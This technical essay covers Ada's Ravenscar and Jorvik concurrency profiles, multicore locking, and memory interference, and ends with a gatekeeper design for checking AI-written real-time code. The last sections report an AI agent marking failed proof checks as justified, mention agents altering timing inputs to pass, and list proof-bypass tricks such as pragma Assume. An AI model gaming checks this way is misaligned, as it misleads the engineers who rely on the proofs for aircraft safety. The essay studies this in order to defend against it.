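Under the Ada Reference Manual's definition, a barrier may combine values stored in the object with comparisons, logical operators, membership tests and conditional expressions. The definition does not include ordinary arithmetic on variables, and an addition could overflow and raise an exception. A variable index would need a run-time check, which could also raise an exception. AdaCore regrets that `not Is_Full`, which calls a function, is illegal, because a named function can be clearer than the comparison it contains. For conditions like these, the programmer can still calculate a Boolean in advance, as under Ravenscar.

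The GNAT documentation is inconsistent on this point. GCC's *Pure_Barriers* omits membership tests and conditional expressions from its list of what an entry barrier may contain, while AdaCore's GNAT manual includes both.

AdaCore regards most of the other changes as conveniences. One is the relative delay, which is useful for controlling an electrical relay that burns out if it switches too often. The task waits for a fixed time after each switch, and if another task preempts it before the wait begins, the relay just goes longer between switches. Ravenscar programs could already do this by delaying until the current time plus an interval. AdaCore still expects periodic tasks to use `delay until`.

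Without the heap restriction, GNAT would silently place some objects on the heap even though the source code contains no `new`. One example is a protected object containing a text whose length the program reads from its configuration at start-up. AdaCore therefore added two restrictions to Jorvik that prevent this only for tasks and protected objects, so GNAT rejects the declaration. Neither restriction is in the Ada 2022 standard, so another compiler may accept it.

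### The buffer in Jorvik

With two entries and comparisons in the barriers, the telemetry buffer needs no suspension objects:

```ada
protected Outbox is
   entry Put  (M : in Message);
   entry Take (M : out Message);
private
   Stored    : Message_Array (1 .. 8);
   Next_In   : Positive := 1;
   Next_Out  : Positive := 1;
   Count     : Natural  := 0;
end Outbox;

protected body Outbox is
   entry Put (M : in Message) when Count < 8 is
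   begin
      Stored (Next_In) := M;
      Next_In := Next_In mod 8 + 1;
      Count   := Count + 1;
   end Put;

   entry Take (M : out Message) when Count > 0 is
   begin
      M        := Stored (Next_Out);
      Next_Out := Next_Out mod 8 + 1;
      Count    := Count - 1;
   end Take;
end Outbox;
```

A programmer would write the buffer the same way in full Ada. The barriers always reflect the current count, so there are no signals that could become outdated, and several senders and receivers can wait.

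Jorvik removes Ravenscar's limit of one waiting task per entry queue without setting a higher one. The Ada Reference Manual states that Jorvik does not apply `Max_Entry_Queue_Length`. Queues still cannot grow without bound, because the program has a fixed number of tasks and each can wait in only one queue at a time. In a program with 12 tasks, while one task is using `Outbox`, at most 11 others can be waiting for it.

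The programmer can set a lower limit for each entry:

```ada
entry Put  (M : in Message)  with Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 4;
entry Take (M : out Message) with Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1;
```

The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Entry Queuing Policies* sets the default maximum queue length to -1, which means no additional limit. If a call would make a queue longer than its stated limit, the caller gets `Program_Error`. GNATprove can check these limits before the program runs.

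When several tasks can wait on the same entry, the order in which they are served matters. By default, Ada serves them in order of arrival, so a high-priority task can wait behind several lower-priority ones. A program can instead select `Priority_Queuing`, which serves the highest-priority caller first.

### What the extra features cost

After a Ravenscar protected procedure finishes, the run-time system checks at most one barrier and carries out at most one waiting call. Under Jorvik, it loops, checking the barriers, carrying out a call that can proceed, then checking again because that call may have opened another entry.

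Rogers, Ruiz and colleagues (2017), in *A New Profile Based on Ravenscar*, measured the cost of this loop in AdaCore's extended profile, Jorvik's forerunner. They ran the European Space Agency's Ravenscar benchmarks on two run-time libraries that differed only in the profile they supported:

| Operation | Extra time with the extended profile |
|---|---|
| Entry call, barrier open | 54% |
| Entry call, barrier closed, so the caller joins the queue | 25% |
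| Protected procedure call, object with a closed entry | 13% |
| Reading an entry's `Count` from a procedure of the same object | 21% |
| Reading an entry's `Caller` | 58% |

Protected objects without entries were no slower, because the library has a separate routine for them. Reading `Caller`, which identifies the task that made the call, takes longer because another task may be executing the call for that task.

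Rogers and colleagues judge the overhead acceptable and point out that an increase from two instructions to three would count as 50%. They give no absolute times, and the effect on a complete program depends on how often it uses entries. If a task runs for 1 millisecond per release and spends 20 microseconds of that in entry calls, a 54% increase in entry-call time adds about 11 microseconds, or 1%. The benchmarks were Ravenscar programs, so they measured the overhead of having the new features available, but not how long a protected operation takes when several tasks are waiting.

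The timing analysis should include that second overhead. As in the earlier `Buffer_Cleared` example, one task may execute the calls of all the waiting tasks. This avoids a switch to each of them, but it can increase that task's execution time C and the blocking term B of a more urgent task.

Rogers and colleagues argue that response-time analysis remains possible because this work is bounded. Suppose `Put` takes 20 microseconds and `Take` takes 30, in a program with 12 tasks. Without stated limits, the engineer has to assume one call to `Take` and 11 waiting calls of up to 30 microseconds each, for a total of 30 + 11 × 30 = 360 microseconds. With limits of 4 waiting calls to `Put` and 1 to `Take`, the total falls to 30 + 4 × 20 + 1 × 30 = 140 microseconds. Both totals exclude the time to evaluate barriers.

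Even 140 microseconds is far too high for this buffer. Tasks can wait for messages only when the buffer is empty and for room only when it is full, and each completed call lets at most one waiting call proceed. The real maximum is therefore one `Put` and one `Take`, or 50 microseconds. The engineer has to reason about the buffer's logic to use that figure, but not to use the safe bound that the queue limits give.

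### Which profile AdaCore recommends

AdaCore's *Concurrency (CON)*, part of its coding guidelines for high-integrity software, recommends Ravenscar for programs that need the most stringent analyses and have the tightest timing. It suggests considering Jorvik when a project can tolerate slightly more complexity. AdaCore's introduction to Jorvik also recommends Ravenscar when a program needs the smallest code or the highest speed.

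The profiles differ most clearly in the evidence needed for the run-time system. Jorvik's loop and queues add code that a certification project would have to examine. In 2017, AdaCore supplied a small library for Ravenscar, meant for certification, and fuller ones for the extended profile. Timing analysis works under both profiles, and GNATprove accepts both, so neither timing analysis nor the use of SPARK is enough to decide between them.

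### What a similar Java subset cannot express

Safety-Critical Java, a restricted form of Java for critical real-time software, has three levels of restriction. Level 0 is a cyclic executive. Level 1 has preemptive priorities and code that runs to completion each time a clock or event releases it. Level 2 adds threads that can suspend themselves, as well as groups of activities that start and stop independently.

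Luckcuck, Wellings and Cavalcanti (2016), in *Safety-Critical Java*, looked for programs that need Level 2. They rate Ravenscar as similar in complexity to Level 1, but the two differ in what they can express. The table applies Ravenscar's rules to the main cases from their study:

| Requirement | Level 1 | Ravenscar |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks run through every mode while others change | Every task has to restart with each mode | All tasks exist throughout, and those for other modes sleep |
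| An event starts periodic work | Not possible | Possible, but the task has two kinds of release |
| A task works through a burst of data | Not possible, because pending releases do not queue | Possible, with a buffer in a protected object |
| A task waits for a slow device without using the processor | Not possible | Possible, but timing analysis requires splitting the task |
| Separately developed subsystems start and stop | Not possible | Packages can separate the code, but tasks cannot end |

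One of the study's examples is a spacecraft thruster. An astronaut starts it and sets how long it should fire. The program must adjust the valves at regular intervals, because they drift, and then wait for the next command. A Level 1 program cannot do this. Under Ravenscar, the task would wait for a signal and then run a periodic loop, as `Tracker` does.

Ravenscar can therefore express more than Level 1, mainly because its tasks may wait at any point outside a protected object. But programs with hard deadlines have little use for much of this freedom. Level 1 prevents code from suspending itself halfway through its work. A compiler enforcing Ravenscar accepts such code, so the engineer has to avoid it or do a harder timing analysis. Jorvik changes little in the table, except that it lets several tasks wait for data from the same buffer.

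Luckcuck and colleagues found a use for every Level 2 feature they examined, but they used selected examples, such as a space shuttle and a train control system, so the study does not show how often real projects need these features. It does show that the features can add complexity. Stopping a group of activities was especially complicated because the draft specification let any activity request the end of any sequence of groups. The researchers modeled the shutdown rules for a program with one group and two threads that shared a one-place buffer, and the model had 4,539,021 states. Allowing requests to pass up only one level at a time reduced the number of states by 94.5%, to 249,869. Ravenscar and Jorvik avoid the problem because their tasks never terminate.

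Level 2 still cannot isolate the timing of separate subsystems. If one runs too long, it can delay another, so engineers have to analyze the whole program together. Luckcuck and colleagues propose giving each subsystem a budget, such as 40 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, and suspending its activities when the budget runs out. Ada's package `Ada.Execution_Time.Group_Budgets` supports such budgets, but both Ravenscar and Jorvik ban it.

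## What is lost on several processor cores

Single-core processors are becoming scarce, as Ruiz notes in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, so designers of critical systems increasingly have to use multicore chips. Ravenscar and Jorvik both allow multicore execution, but some of their guarantees depend on having only one core. With several cores, a task may have to wait for a lock, deadlock becomes possible again, and a task's execution time depends on activity on the other cores.

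### A fixed core for each task

Since Ada 2012, programmers have been able to choose a task's core in its declaration:

```ada
task Attitude_Control with Priority => 20, CPU => 1;
task Route_Planner    with Priority => 10, CPU => 2;
```

`No_Dynamic_CPU_Assignment` permanently fixes the core each task runs on. The Ada Reference Manual advises compiler vendors to give each core its own ready queue, the list of tasks waiting to run, so that each core schedules its tasks independently. Since all tasks share one core by default, a Ravenscar program moved unchanged to a four-core chip leaves three cores idle.

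AdaCore added this scheme to its run-time system in 2010. *Design and Implementation of a Ravenscar Extension for Multiprocessors* (Chouteau and Ruiz) describes the design. In the current version, each core has a ready queue that only it can change. When a task on core 1 opens an entry for a task on core 2, the run-time system interrupts core 2, which then updates its own queue.

An engineer can still calculate response times core by core, counting only the higher-priority tasks on the same core. In the earlier example, the planner took 80 milliseconds to finish because the attitude and navigation tasks kept preempting it. If it shared nothing with them, it would finish in 40 milliseconds on its own core.

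Assigning each task permanently to one core can waste capacity. Three tasks that each need 60% of a core need 180% in total, which is less than the 200% that two cores provide, but two of the tasks would have to share a core and would need 120% of it.

The manual also warns that with several cores "many guarantees of single CPU scheduling no longer apply". For example, two tasks of equal priority on one core cannot preempt each other, so they can safely share an ordinary variable if neither suspends itself during an update. On two cores they can run at the same time, so the same code has a data race.

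### Why a task can find an object occupied

Suppose the logger, with priority 5, runs on core 1, and the attitude task, with priority 20, runs on core 2. Both use `Readings`, which has a ceiling of 20.

1. The logger enters `Readings`, and its priority rises to 20. No other task with a priority of 20 or less can now start on core 1.
2. The attitude task becomes ready on core 2. It is the most urgent task in that core's queue, so it starts.
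3. The attitude task calls `Readings`. Its priority is not above the ceiling, so the call passes the ceiling check.
4. The logger is still inside.

On one processor, the attitude task could not have started in step 2. Raising the logger's priority has no effect on core 2, so the run-time system needs a real lock to protect the data. The attitude task usually waits by spinning, repeatedly checking the lock without giving up its core. Under AdaIC's *Protected Subprograms and Protected Actions*, such a task does not count as blocked, even though it cannot proceed.

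The limit of one delay per release also no longer holds, because the attitude task may now have to wait each time it uses a shared object. Preemption on the other core can lengthen these waits. If the logger needs `Readings` for 1 more millisecond but a task with priority 25 preempts it on core 1 for 10 milliseconds, the attitude task spins for 11 milliseconds, even though it shares no data with the preempting task. Meanwhile, no other task with a priority of 20 or less can run on core 2.

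### A deadlock on two cores

In an earlier example, `Log.Save` called `Radio.Count_Saved`, and `Radio.Send` called `Log.Count_Sent`. With equal ceilings of 14, this code was safe on one processor. It can deadlock if the logger runs on core 1 and the command handler on core 2:

| Step | Logger, core 1 | Command handler, core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `Log.Save` and locks `Log` | Calls `Radio.Send` and locks `Radio` |
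| 2 | Calls `Radio.Count_Saved` and spins | Calls `Log.Count_Sent` and spins |

Each task holds the object that the other needs. Both spin forever at priority 14, so no other task with priority 14 or less can run on either core. The code follows Ravenscar's rules and raises no exception, because the ceilings are equal and neither task suspends itself. GNATprove's comparison of the ceilings would not reveal the fault either.

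In *Locking Policies for Multiprocessor Ada*, Burns and Wellings describe a common way to prevent deadlock, which is to number the objects and let a task call only objects with a higher number than any it already holds. In a deadlock, each task in a circle waits for an object held by the next, so the numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the first, which is impossible.

If `Log` is number 1 and `Radio` is number 2, `Log.Save` may call `Radio`, but `Radio.Send` may not call `Log`. The command handler can instead call `Log.Count_Sent` after `Radio.Send` returns, though the two counts may then briefly disagree.

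Neither profile requires such an order, but a programmer can use the existing ceiling check to enforce one by giving a different ceiling to each object shared by tasks on different cores. With ceilings of 14 for `Log` and 15 for `Radio`, the call from `Radio.Send` to `Log` raises `Program_Error`, and GNATprove can find the error before the program runs. However, a task using `Radio` then also delays tasks with priority 15 on its core.

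Another solution is to merge `Log` and `Radio` into one protected object, which removes the nested calls. Tasks that need only the radio must then wait for tasks that need only the log. Brandenburg (2019), in *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols*, found that many proposed locking methods for multiprocessors forbid nested locks or replace them with a single lock for the group.

Ruiz writes that the static execution model prevents deadlocks "by construction", but on several cores this is true only if the program also avoids circular nesting. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Multiprocessor Implementation* warns that busy-waiting (spinning) can cause deadlock.

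### Sharing only within a core

In Ada 2022, a programmer can also assign a protected object to a core:

```ada
protected Readings with Priority => 20, CPU => 1 is
```

Only tasks on core 1 may now call `Readings`, and calls from other cores raise `Program_Error`. Tasks don't need to spin to access the object, and the single-processor argument applies to it again. Ruiz recommends handling a device's interrupts on the same core as the tasks that use the device, which also avoids locks between cores for the data they share.

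This works well if the designer can divide the program into groups of tasks that rarely exchange data. But if the attitude task on core 1 uses positions from a navigation task on core 2, at least one object usually has to remain accessible from both cores.

### Spinning in order of arrival

If several tasks spin for the same lock and their order is arbitrary, one of them may have to wait while others repeatedly get ahead of it. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Admission Policies* defines a policy that serves them in order of arrival, which a program selects with one line:

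```ada
pragma Admission_Policy (FIFO_Spinning);
```

Without this line, the order depends on the compiler. Ruiz describes a similar lock in AdaCore's run-time system. That lock gives each caller a numbered ticket.

Serving tasks in order of arrival gives a simple bound on waiting time if no task can lose its core while it spins or uses the object. At most one task per core can then be waiting for the object or using it. With n cores and operations of length c, a task waits at most (n − 1) × c and finishes its own operation within n × c. For four cores and operations of 20 microseconds, the longest wait is 60 microseconds and the longest total time is 80 microseconds.

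Ruiz gives the same bound for the longest wait, but the formula includes only time spent inside the object. If a task with a priority above the ceiling can preempt the holder, as in the 11-millisecond example, the engineer has to add the time the holder spends preempted.

A programmer can prevent such preemption by giving every shared object a ceiling above the priorities of all tasks, but then even the most urgent task on each core has to wait for operations it never uses. If tasks on four cores each hold a shared object for 2 milliseconds at a time, a low-priority task can occupy its core for 8 milliseconds without being preempted. Burns and Wellings conclude that no protocol is better when all deadlines can still be met, but that this one is not good enough for every program.

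A task could also suspend itself while it waits, which frees the core for other work. But Burns and Wellings point out in *A Schedulability Compatible Multiprocessor Resource Sharing Protocol* that a lower-priority task may then delay the waiting task again when it resumes. Suspending and resuming can also take much longer than a short protected operation. Brandenburg therefore considers spinning better for short operations and suspension necessary for long ones, although the length at which suspension becomes necessary depends on the system.

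### MrsP: waiting tasks help the holder

Burns and Wellings proposed the Multiprocessor resource sharing Protocol (MrsP) to bound the wait for a shared object without delaying the most urgent tasks. Waiting tasks queue in order of arrival and spin at the object's ceiling priority, so more urgent tasks can still preempt them. If the holder is preempted, it can finish on the core of a task spinning for the object.

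In the example with `Readings`, the priority-25 task preempts the logger on core 1 while the attitude task spins on core 2. Under MrsP, the logger moves to core 2 and runs there at priority 21, just above the spinning task. It leaves `Readings` after 1 millisecond and returns to core 1. The attitude task then enters, having waited about 1 millisecond instead of 11.

MrsP also gives each object a separate ceiling on every core, equal to the highest priority of the tasks there that use it. Suppose the command handler on core 1, with priority 14, shares an object with the logger on core 2. The logger spins at priority 5, so it does not delay a route planner with priority 10 that is also on core 2. Ada has only one ceiling per object, so in the simpler version that Burns and Wellings designed for Ada, the logger would spin at priority 14 and delay the planner.

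The response-time equation keeps its form, with the sum limited to higher-priority tasks on the same core. The other change is that each use of an object costs

e = n × c

instead of c, where n is the number of cores with tasks that use the object. At most one task per core can be waiting for the object or using it. In the worst case, the last one in the queue completes the operations of the n − 1 tasks ahead of it and then its own. The execution time Cᵢ of task i therefore includes e for every use of an object, and its blocking term Bᵢ is the largest e among the objects through which a lower-priority task on the same core can block it. An object that tasks on only one core use still costs c.

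Suppose the attitude task and the planner from the earlier example each spend 2 milliseconds per release in a shared object, and the planner moves to a second core. Each use now costs 2 × 2 = 4 milliseconds, so the attitude task's C rises from 5 to 7 and the planner's from 40 to 42. The response times, in milliseconds, are:

| Task | One core, ceiling locking | Two cores, MrsP |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 7 | 7 |
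| Navigation | 17 | 17 |
| Planner | 80 | 42 |

The planner gains far more from having its own core than it loses by waiting for the object. These figures exclude the time needed to move tasks between cores. In a prototype on a four-core Intel processor running Linux, each move took about 8 microseconds. Moving to another core and back would take about 16 microseconds, almost as long as a 20-microsecond protected operation.

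*Supporting Nested Resources in MrsP* (Garrido, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) showed that the original formula could underestimate the time needed for nested calls. Suppose two cores use `Log`, whose operation calls `Radio` once, and two other cores use `Radio` directly. Each object needs 10 microseconds for its own work. Up to three tasks can be at `Radio`, one of them through `Log`, so using `Radio` can take 3 × 10 = 30 microseconds. Using `Log` can take 2 × (10 + 30) = 80, because the task ahead in its queue may also have to wait for `Radio`. Adding separate times for the two objects would give only 20 + 30 = 50. The corrected formula also requires a fixed nesting order, which prevents deadlock.

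MrsP moves tasks between cores, which conflicts with how the profiles currently work. Burns and Wellings recommended adding it to the next version of Ada if a full implementation proved successful. Ada 2022 adopted their proposal for waiting in order of arrival but did not adopt MrsP. Developers have, however, implemented MrsP in the operating system RTEMS and in Litmus, a research extension of Linux.

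*FRAP* (2024) proposes a protocol that sets the spinning priority separately for each task and object. Brandenburg's survey of work up to 2018 found no generally accepted standard for multiprocessor locking.

### Competition for memory

Tasks on different cores can delay each other even if they share no data, because their cores usually share a cache, the connection to main memory, and the memory itself. Ravenscar and Jorvik do not restrict how often a task uses any of these.

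In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026), Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues examined a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with four cores. Each core has private first-level caches, and all four share a second-level cache. A task on one core can fill the shared cache and push out another task's data. The private caches do not fully protect against this, because everything in them must also be in the shared cache. When the shared cache discards an item, the private cache may lose it too.

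Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. If tasks on several cores need different rows of the same bank, their requests must take turns. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, calculated the speed that a memory can guarantee in this case. A bank delivers 64 bytes about every 60 nanoseconds, or roughly 1 gigabyte per second. Their measurements agree:

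| Computer | Highest rated speed (MB/s) | Measured speed with one bank (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 12,800 | 939 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 17,100 | 945 |
| Jetson Orin AGX | 204,800 | 1,042 |

The Jetson's memory is rated at 16 times the speed of the Raspberry Pi 4's, but its guaranteed speed is only about a tenth higher. When Sullivan and colleagues ran four copies of a test program on four cores, all using the same memory bank, each copy received data at about a quarter of the speed that one copy could get alone.

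Sullivan and colleagues also wrote a hostile program that sends all its requests to one bank. On several computers, it severely slowed programs running on other cores, even though it generated little memory traffic in total. Ordinary programs usually spread their requests over many banks, so such slowdowns are not typical. But a hard deadline must hold in the worst case, and an engineer who measures a task running alone could greatly underestimate its worst-case execution time.

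Analysis tools must therefore consider which tasks run at the same time. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) calculates how much each task on another core adds to a benchmark's execution-time bound by competing for the cache. Because of this interference, a change to the route planner on core 2 can make the attitude task on core 1 miss its deadline even though neither calls the other, a weakness similar to one in cyclic executives.

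Engineers can limit the interference by giving each core a memory budget and stopping the core when its budget runs out. These budgets usually treat memory as a single unit, so they must be set low in case every request goes to the same bank. Sullivan and colleagues designed hardware that sets a separate budget for each bank. In simulations, tasks without deadlines did 5.74 times as much work on average as they did under a conventional budget, with the same protection for real-time tasks.

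Khelassi and colleagues propose measuring how much the tasks in each pair slow each other down, then using Linux to keep the worst pairs from running at the same time. They also trained a model to find the code most sensitive to interference, but its accuracy was 72%, so its predictions cannot replace a safe bound.

### Guidance for avionics

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) explains how developers can show that multicore avionics comply with the agency's rules. It applies when a processor has at least two active cores and its software or hardware is assigned assurance level A, B or C, the three most demanding. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's counterpart is *Use of multi-core processors* (2022). Neither document is mandatory, so developers may propose other ways to comply.

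The FAA asks developers to identify every interference channel, meaning any property of the hardware or software platform that lets tasks interfere with each other. They must then verify that they have dealt with the channels that matter. For level C software that does not need strict separation, developers may skip this analysis, but must then test the software with all the cores' programs running.

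Likewise, a developer may determine a program's worst-case execution time without running the software on the other cores only after showing that interference is under control. Otherwise, the developer must calculate the time and confirm it on the actual processor with all the software running. The FAA considers simulation less reliable because interference depends on proprietary mechanisms inside the chip.

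One of the guidance's main assumptions is that tasks stay on the cores assigned to them at start-up. Ravenscar and Jorvik fit this assumption, but MrsP does not fit it easily because it can move tasks between cores during operation. The guidance does not cover such movement, although a developer may try to justify a restricted and predictable form of it.

Ruiz argues that the small run-time system also helps with certification. In AdaCore's version, only 15 conditional constructs distinguish the multicore library from the single-core one, and the compiler removes the multicore code when a program uses one core. The part that implements restricted tasking now has about 11,000 lines of Ada, compared with about 1,400 in the earlier library for the ERC32 space processor. The two counts may not cover the same functions.

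The run-time system controls tasks, clocks and interrupts, but Ruiz leaves shared caches and competition for memory to the application's designer. One alternative is a hypervisor, a layer of software that separates programs and gives each its own share of time and memory. It isolates faults better, but developers must certify it too and include its overhead in the timing analysis.

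## Using the profile to check concurrent code written by AI

Ravenscar's rules apply to a program's text regardless of who wrote it, so the checks described so far also work on code from a language model. Together they could form a gatekeeper, a trusted checker that lets AI-written code into a system only if it passes a fixed series of checks. The gatekeeper's usefulness would depend partly on how often AI-written code contains the faults it can detect.

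### Faults in AI-written concurrent code

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, gave 23 language models 115 small problems in concurrent Java and examined the answers with a model checker. These are the results for the four best models, at one attempt per problem:

| Model | Correct programs | Deadlocks | Data races |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 | 5 | 7 |
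| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 1 | 7 |

Other programs failed because they did not compile, raised unhandled exceptions or stopped the model checker early. Some of the deadlocks may be harmless. In the paper's example, two worker threads keep waiting for work after the rest of the program has finished, which is normal for an idle Ravenscar task. Huang and colleagues also read 115 of the programs that had passed and found nine with mistakes the checker had missed.

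AI-written programs for AI accelerators had a higher fault rate. These chips have processing units that run in parallel and must synchronize before one reads what another has written. For *AccelSync*, An, Wang and Qian (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for 40 such programs each. Their checker reported missing synchronization in 23 of the 120 (19.2%), based on static analysis, not on failures on real chips. It reported only 3 of 6,292 programs in a production library, but the manufacturer had already reviewed and tested that library.

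Other results vary with the problem and the prompt. In *Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* (2025), between 82% and 91% of the parallel programs were free of data races, depending on the reasoning method specified in the prompt. *From Prompts to Performance* (2026) describes programs that wrongly shared arrays between threads, which often caused crashes or silently corrupted data. But in *LLM-HPC++* (2025), every program that ChatGPT 5 wrote to compute the Mandelbrot set, a standard exercise in parallel programming, compiled, ran and gave the right result. Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these studies, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes.

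There is much less evidence on timing. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) notes that most coding benchmarks do not adequately reflect real-time requirements. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) had seven models write control software for a simulated microcontroller, with requirements such as timeouts and safety interlocks. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate over the 420 runs but did not pass everything. Because the tests ran against simulated equipment, they show how the software behaved in those runs but do not establish its worst-case response time.

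There appears to be no published test of AI-written Ravenscar or Jorvik code. The closest evidence concerns SPARK without tasking. In results posted in the forum thread *Steelman*, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 19 SPARK exercises. Sixteen of its programs compiled, 12 passed their tests, and GNATprove fully proved nine.

AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which an AI agent translated part of a C++ system for uncrewed aircraft into about 1,000 lines of SPARK. The translation compiled, and the agent corrected a few bugs by comparing the translation's output with the original's. When asked to prove that the code had no run-time errors, the agent failed and added annotations that marked the failed checks as justified. Some checks could not succeed because the agent had copied mistakes from the C++ code, which could calculate a negative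 width for the area a sensor covers. An engineer then worked with the agent on and off for a couple of weeks to prove much of the code. Later, with written instructions based on that experience, the agent completed the proof alone.

### One submission, step by step

Suppose engineers ask an AI to write three tasks for an uncrewed aircraft. `Fuel_Meter` handles pulses from a flow meter, where each pulse stands for a fixed amount of fuel. `Attitude` keeps the aircraft level, and `Telemetry` reports to the ground.

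The profile line, the compiler options and the main program that refers to every package must be in files that the AI cannot edit. The gatekeeper must also reject code that switches checks off. *A benchmark for SPARK proof work*, a forum discussion about testing AI on such proofs, lists several ways to pass without doing the proof. They include `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a condition unproved, and `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which exempts code from SPARK's checks. Given AdaCore's experience, the gatekeeper should also reject justifying annotations unless a person has approved each one.

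The AI's first draft of `Telemetry` uses a select statement to send a heartbeat when no data arrives for half a second. The compiler rejects the statement under Ravenscar, as it would under Jorvik. In the second draft, `Telemetry` is a periodic task, and the program compiles. The engineers now know that the program has exactly three tasks, with fixed priorities. However, the program still stores the remaining fuel in an ordinary variable that `Fuel_Meter` writes and `Telemetry` reads.

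GNATprove reports this as a data race. The AI moves the variable into a protected object, `Tank`, and gives it a ceiling of 10, the priority of `Telemetry`. GNATprove rejects that too, because `Fuel_Meter` also calls `Tank` and has priority 20. With a ceiling of 20, the program passes. Since SPARK does not check for circular waits for signals, the gatekeeper could also reject any program whose diagram of waiting tasks contains a cycle. This would reject some correct programs, but the AI can usually restructure them.

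The execution-time analysis then fails because a loop in `Telemetry` has no limit on its repetitions. The loop compresses the readings until they fit into one radio packet. An annotation could state a limit, but the analyzer might accept it without checking, so the gatekeeper requires a `for` loop with constant bounds. After this change, the analyzer calculates execution times of 1 millisecond for `Fuel_Meter`, 8 for `Attitude` and 21 for `Telemetry`.

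The response-time calculation rejects the program. `Telemetry` runs every 40 milliseconds, and in that time the other two tasks can need 20, so its 21 milliseconds do not fit. The AI reduces the number of readings per packet, which brings the execution time down to 12 milliseconds. If blocking and the run-time system's overhead are small enough to ignore, all three tasks now meet their deadlines (times in milliseconds):

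| Task | Period or minimum separation, and deadline | Execution time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Fuel_Meter` | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| `Attitude` | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| `Telemetry` | 40 | 12 | 32 |

Tests on the aircraft's own computer come last. *PrETi* (2025) points out that functional tests can run in a simulator, but engineers typically measure timing on real hardware. If `Attitude` takes longer than its calculated 8 milliseconds, the analyzer's model of the processor is wrong and the gatekeeper must reject the result. The tests can also find mistakes unrelated to tasking. For example, the program passes all the earlier checks even if `Telemetry` sends the fuel in liters and the ground station reads the number as kilograms.

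### Facts that the gatekeeper cannot derive from the code

The calculation for the three tasks is only as good as the numbers in it, and some of those numbers describe the aircraft, not the program. The gatekeeper needs a source for each that does not depend on the AI:

| Fact | Source outside the AI | Protection while the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| Periods and deadlines | The engineers' requirements | A task that reports late or missing work |
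| Minimum separations | The device's data sheet, or measurements of the device | A delay in the sporadic task; an interrupt handler that times the gaps between events |
| Execution times | The gatekeeper's own analysis, compared with measurements | A high-priority task that reads the other tasks' execution times |
| Behavior of imported code | A library that engineers have reviewed and timed | Checks on the values it returns |

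One reason for this separation is that an AI may carry the same misunderstanding into both the code and the numbers. If it wrongly believes that the flow meter sends at most 100 pulses a second, it will write a task for that rate and state a minimum separation of 10 milliseconds. Comparing the code with the numbers won't reveal the mistake, because they agree.

The other reason is that a number is much easier to change than a program. An agent whose program misses a deadline can make the code faster, which may take many attempts, or double a period in the input to the calculation. The agent in AdaCore's trial took a similar shortcut when it annotated the failed checks, and AdaCore says such behavior is not uncommon. The period also appears in the code, so the gatekeeper can compare that constant with the requirement.

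Imported code needs similar care. In the same trial, the proof needed a more precise bound on the sine function than SPARK provides. The solution was to declare an imported subprogram whose contract stated the bound, and never write its body. SPARK treats such a contract as an axiom. The agent later proposed a similar axiom itself, which was correct, but GNATprove would also have relied on a false one. A gatekeeper should therefore refuse new imports until a person has approved them. Imported code that does have a body may also suspend its caller or run for longer than expected, and the contract and Ravenscar's run-time checks may not reveal either problem.

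People make mistakes in such inputs too. *A benchmark for SPARK proof work* translated a set of existing exercises into SPARK and reports that four of them had contradictory required results that no program could satisfy.

### A program that passes with a false minimum separation

Suppose that the 10-millisecond separation for the flow meter is true only at cruising speed. At full power, the engine burns four times as much fuel and the pulses arrive every 2.5 milliseconds. The AI took the cruising figure from a description of a typical flight, and its task follows the standard sporadic pattern:

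```ada
task body Fuel_Meter is
   Separation : constant Time_Span := Milliseconds (10);
   Earliest   : Time;
begin
   loop
      Suspend_Until_True (Pulse);   --  set by the interrupt handler
      Earliest := Clock + Separation;
      Tank.Subtract_One_Pulse;
      Update_Range;
      delay until Earliest;
   end loop;
end Fuel_Meter;
```

This code compiles under Ravenscar and has no data race. Its execution time is bounded, and the response-time calculation succeeds. It also passes its tests if the test equipment sends pulses at the cruising rate.

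At full power, four pulses arrive every 10 milliseconds, but the task handles only one. The suspension object cannot count pulses, so the program loses the other three. If the aircraft takes off with 60 liters and burns 40 at full power, the program subtracts 10 and reports 50 liters when only 20 are left. Every task meets its deadline, and the program raises no exception.

Without the final delay, `Fuel_Meter` would count every pulse, but `Telemetry` would miss its deadlines, as the planner did in the earlier example when commands arrived too often.

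A better design counts the pulses in the interrupt handler and has a periodic task collect the total every 10 milliseconds. The handler can also set a warning flag if two pulses arrive too close together. The flag then exposes the false figure on the first flight at full power, or earlier if the engineers run the engine on the ground. They still need the flow meter's true maximum rate, because the handler uses processor time for every pulse.

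Even a machine-checked proof has to assume this minimum separation. *PROVE-RT* (2026), which uses language models to write theorem-prover scripts about scheduling, includes it in the definition of a sporadic task. Theorems about such tasks therefore do not apply to a flow meter that sends pulses closer together than the assumed minimum.

### Would AI-written proofs make the restrictions unnecessary?

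Ravenscar keeps programs simple because unrestricted ones were infeasible to analyze. If an AI can prove that a more complicated program is correct, the restrictions may be only a hindrance.

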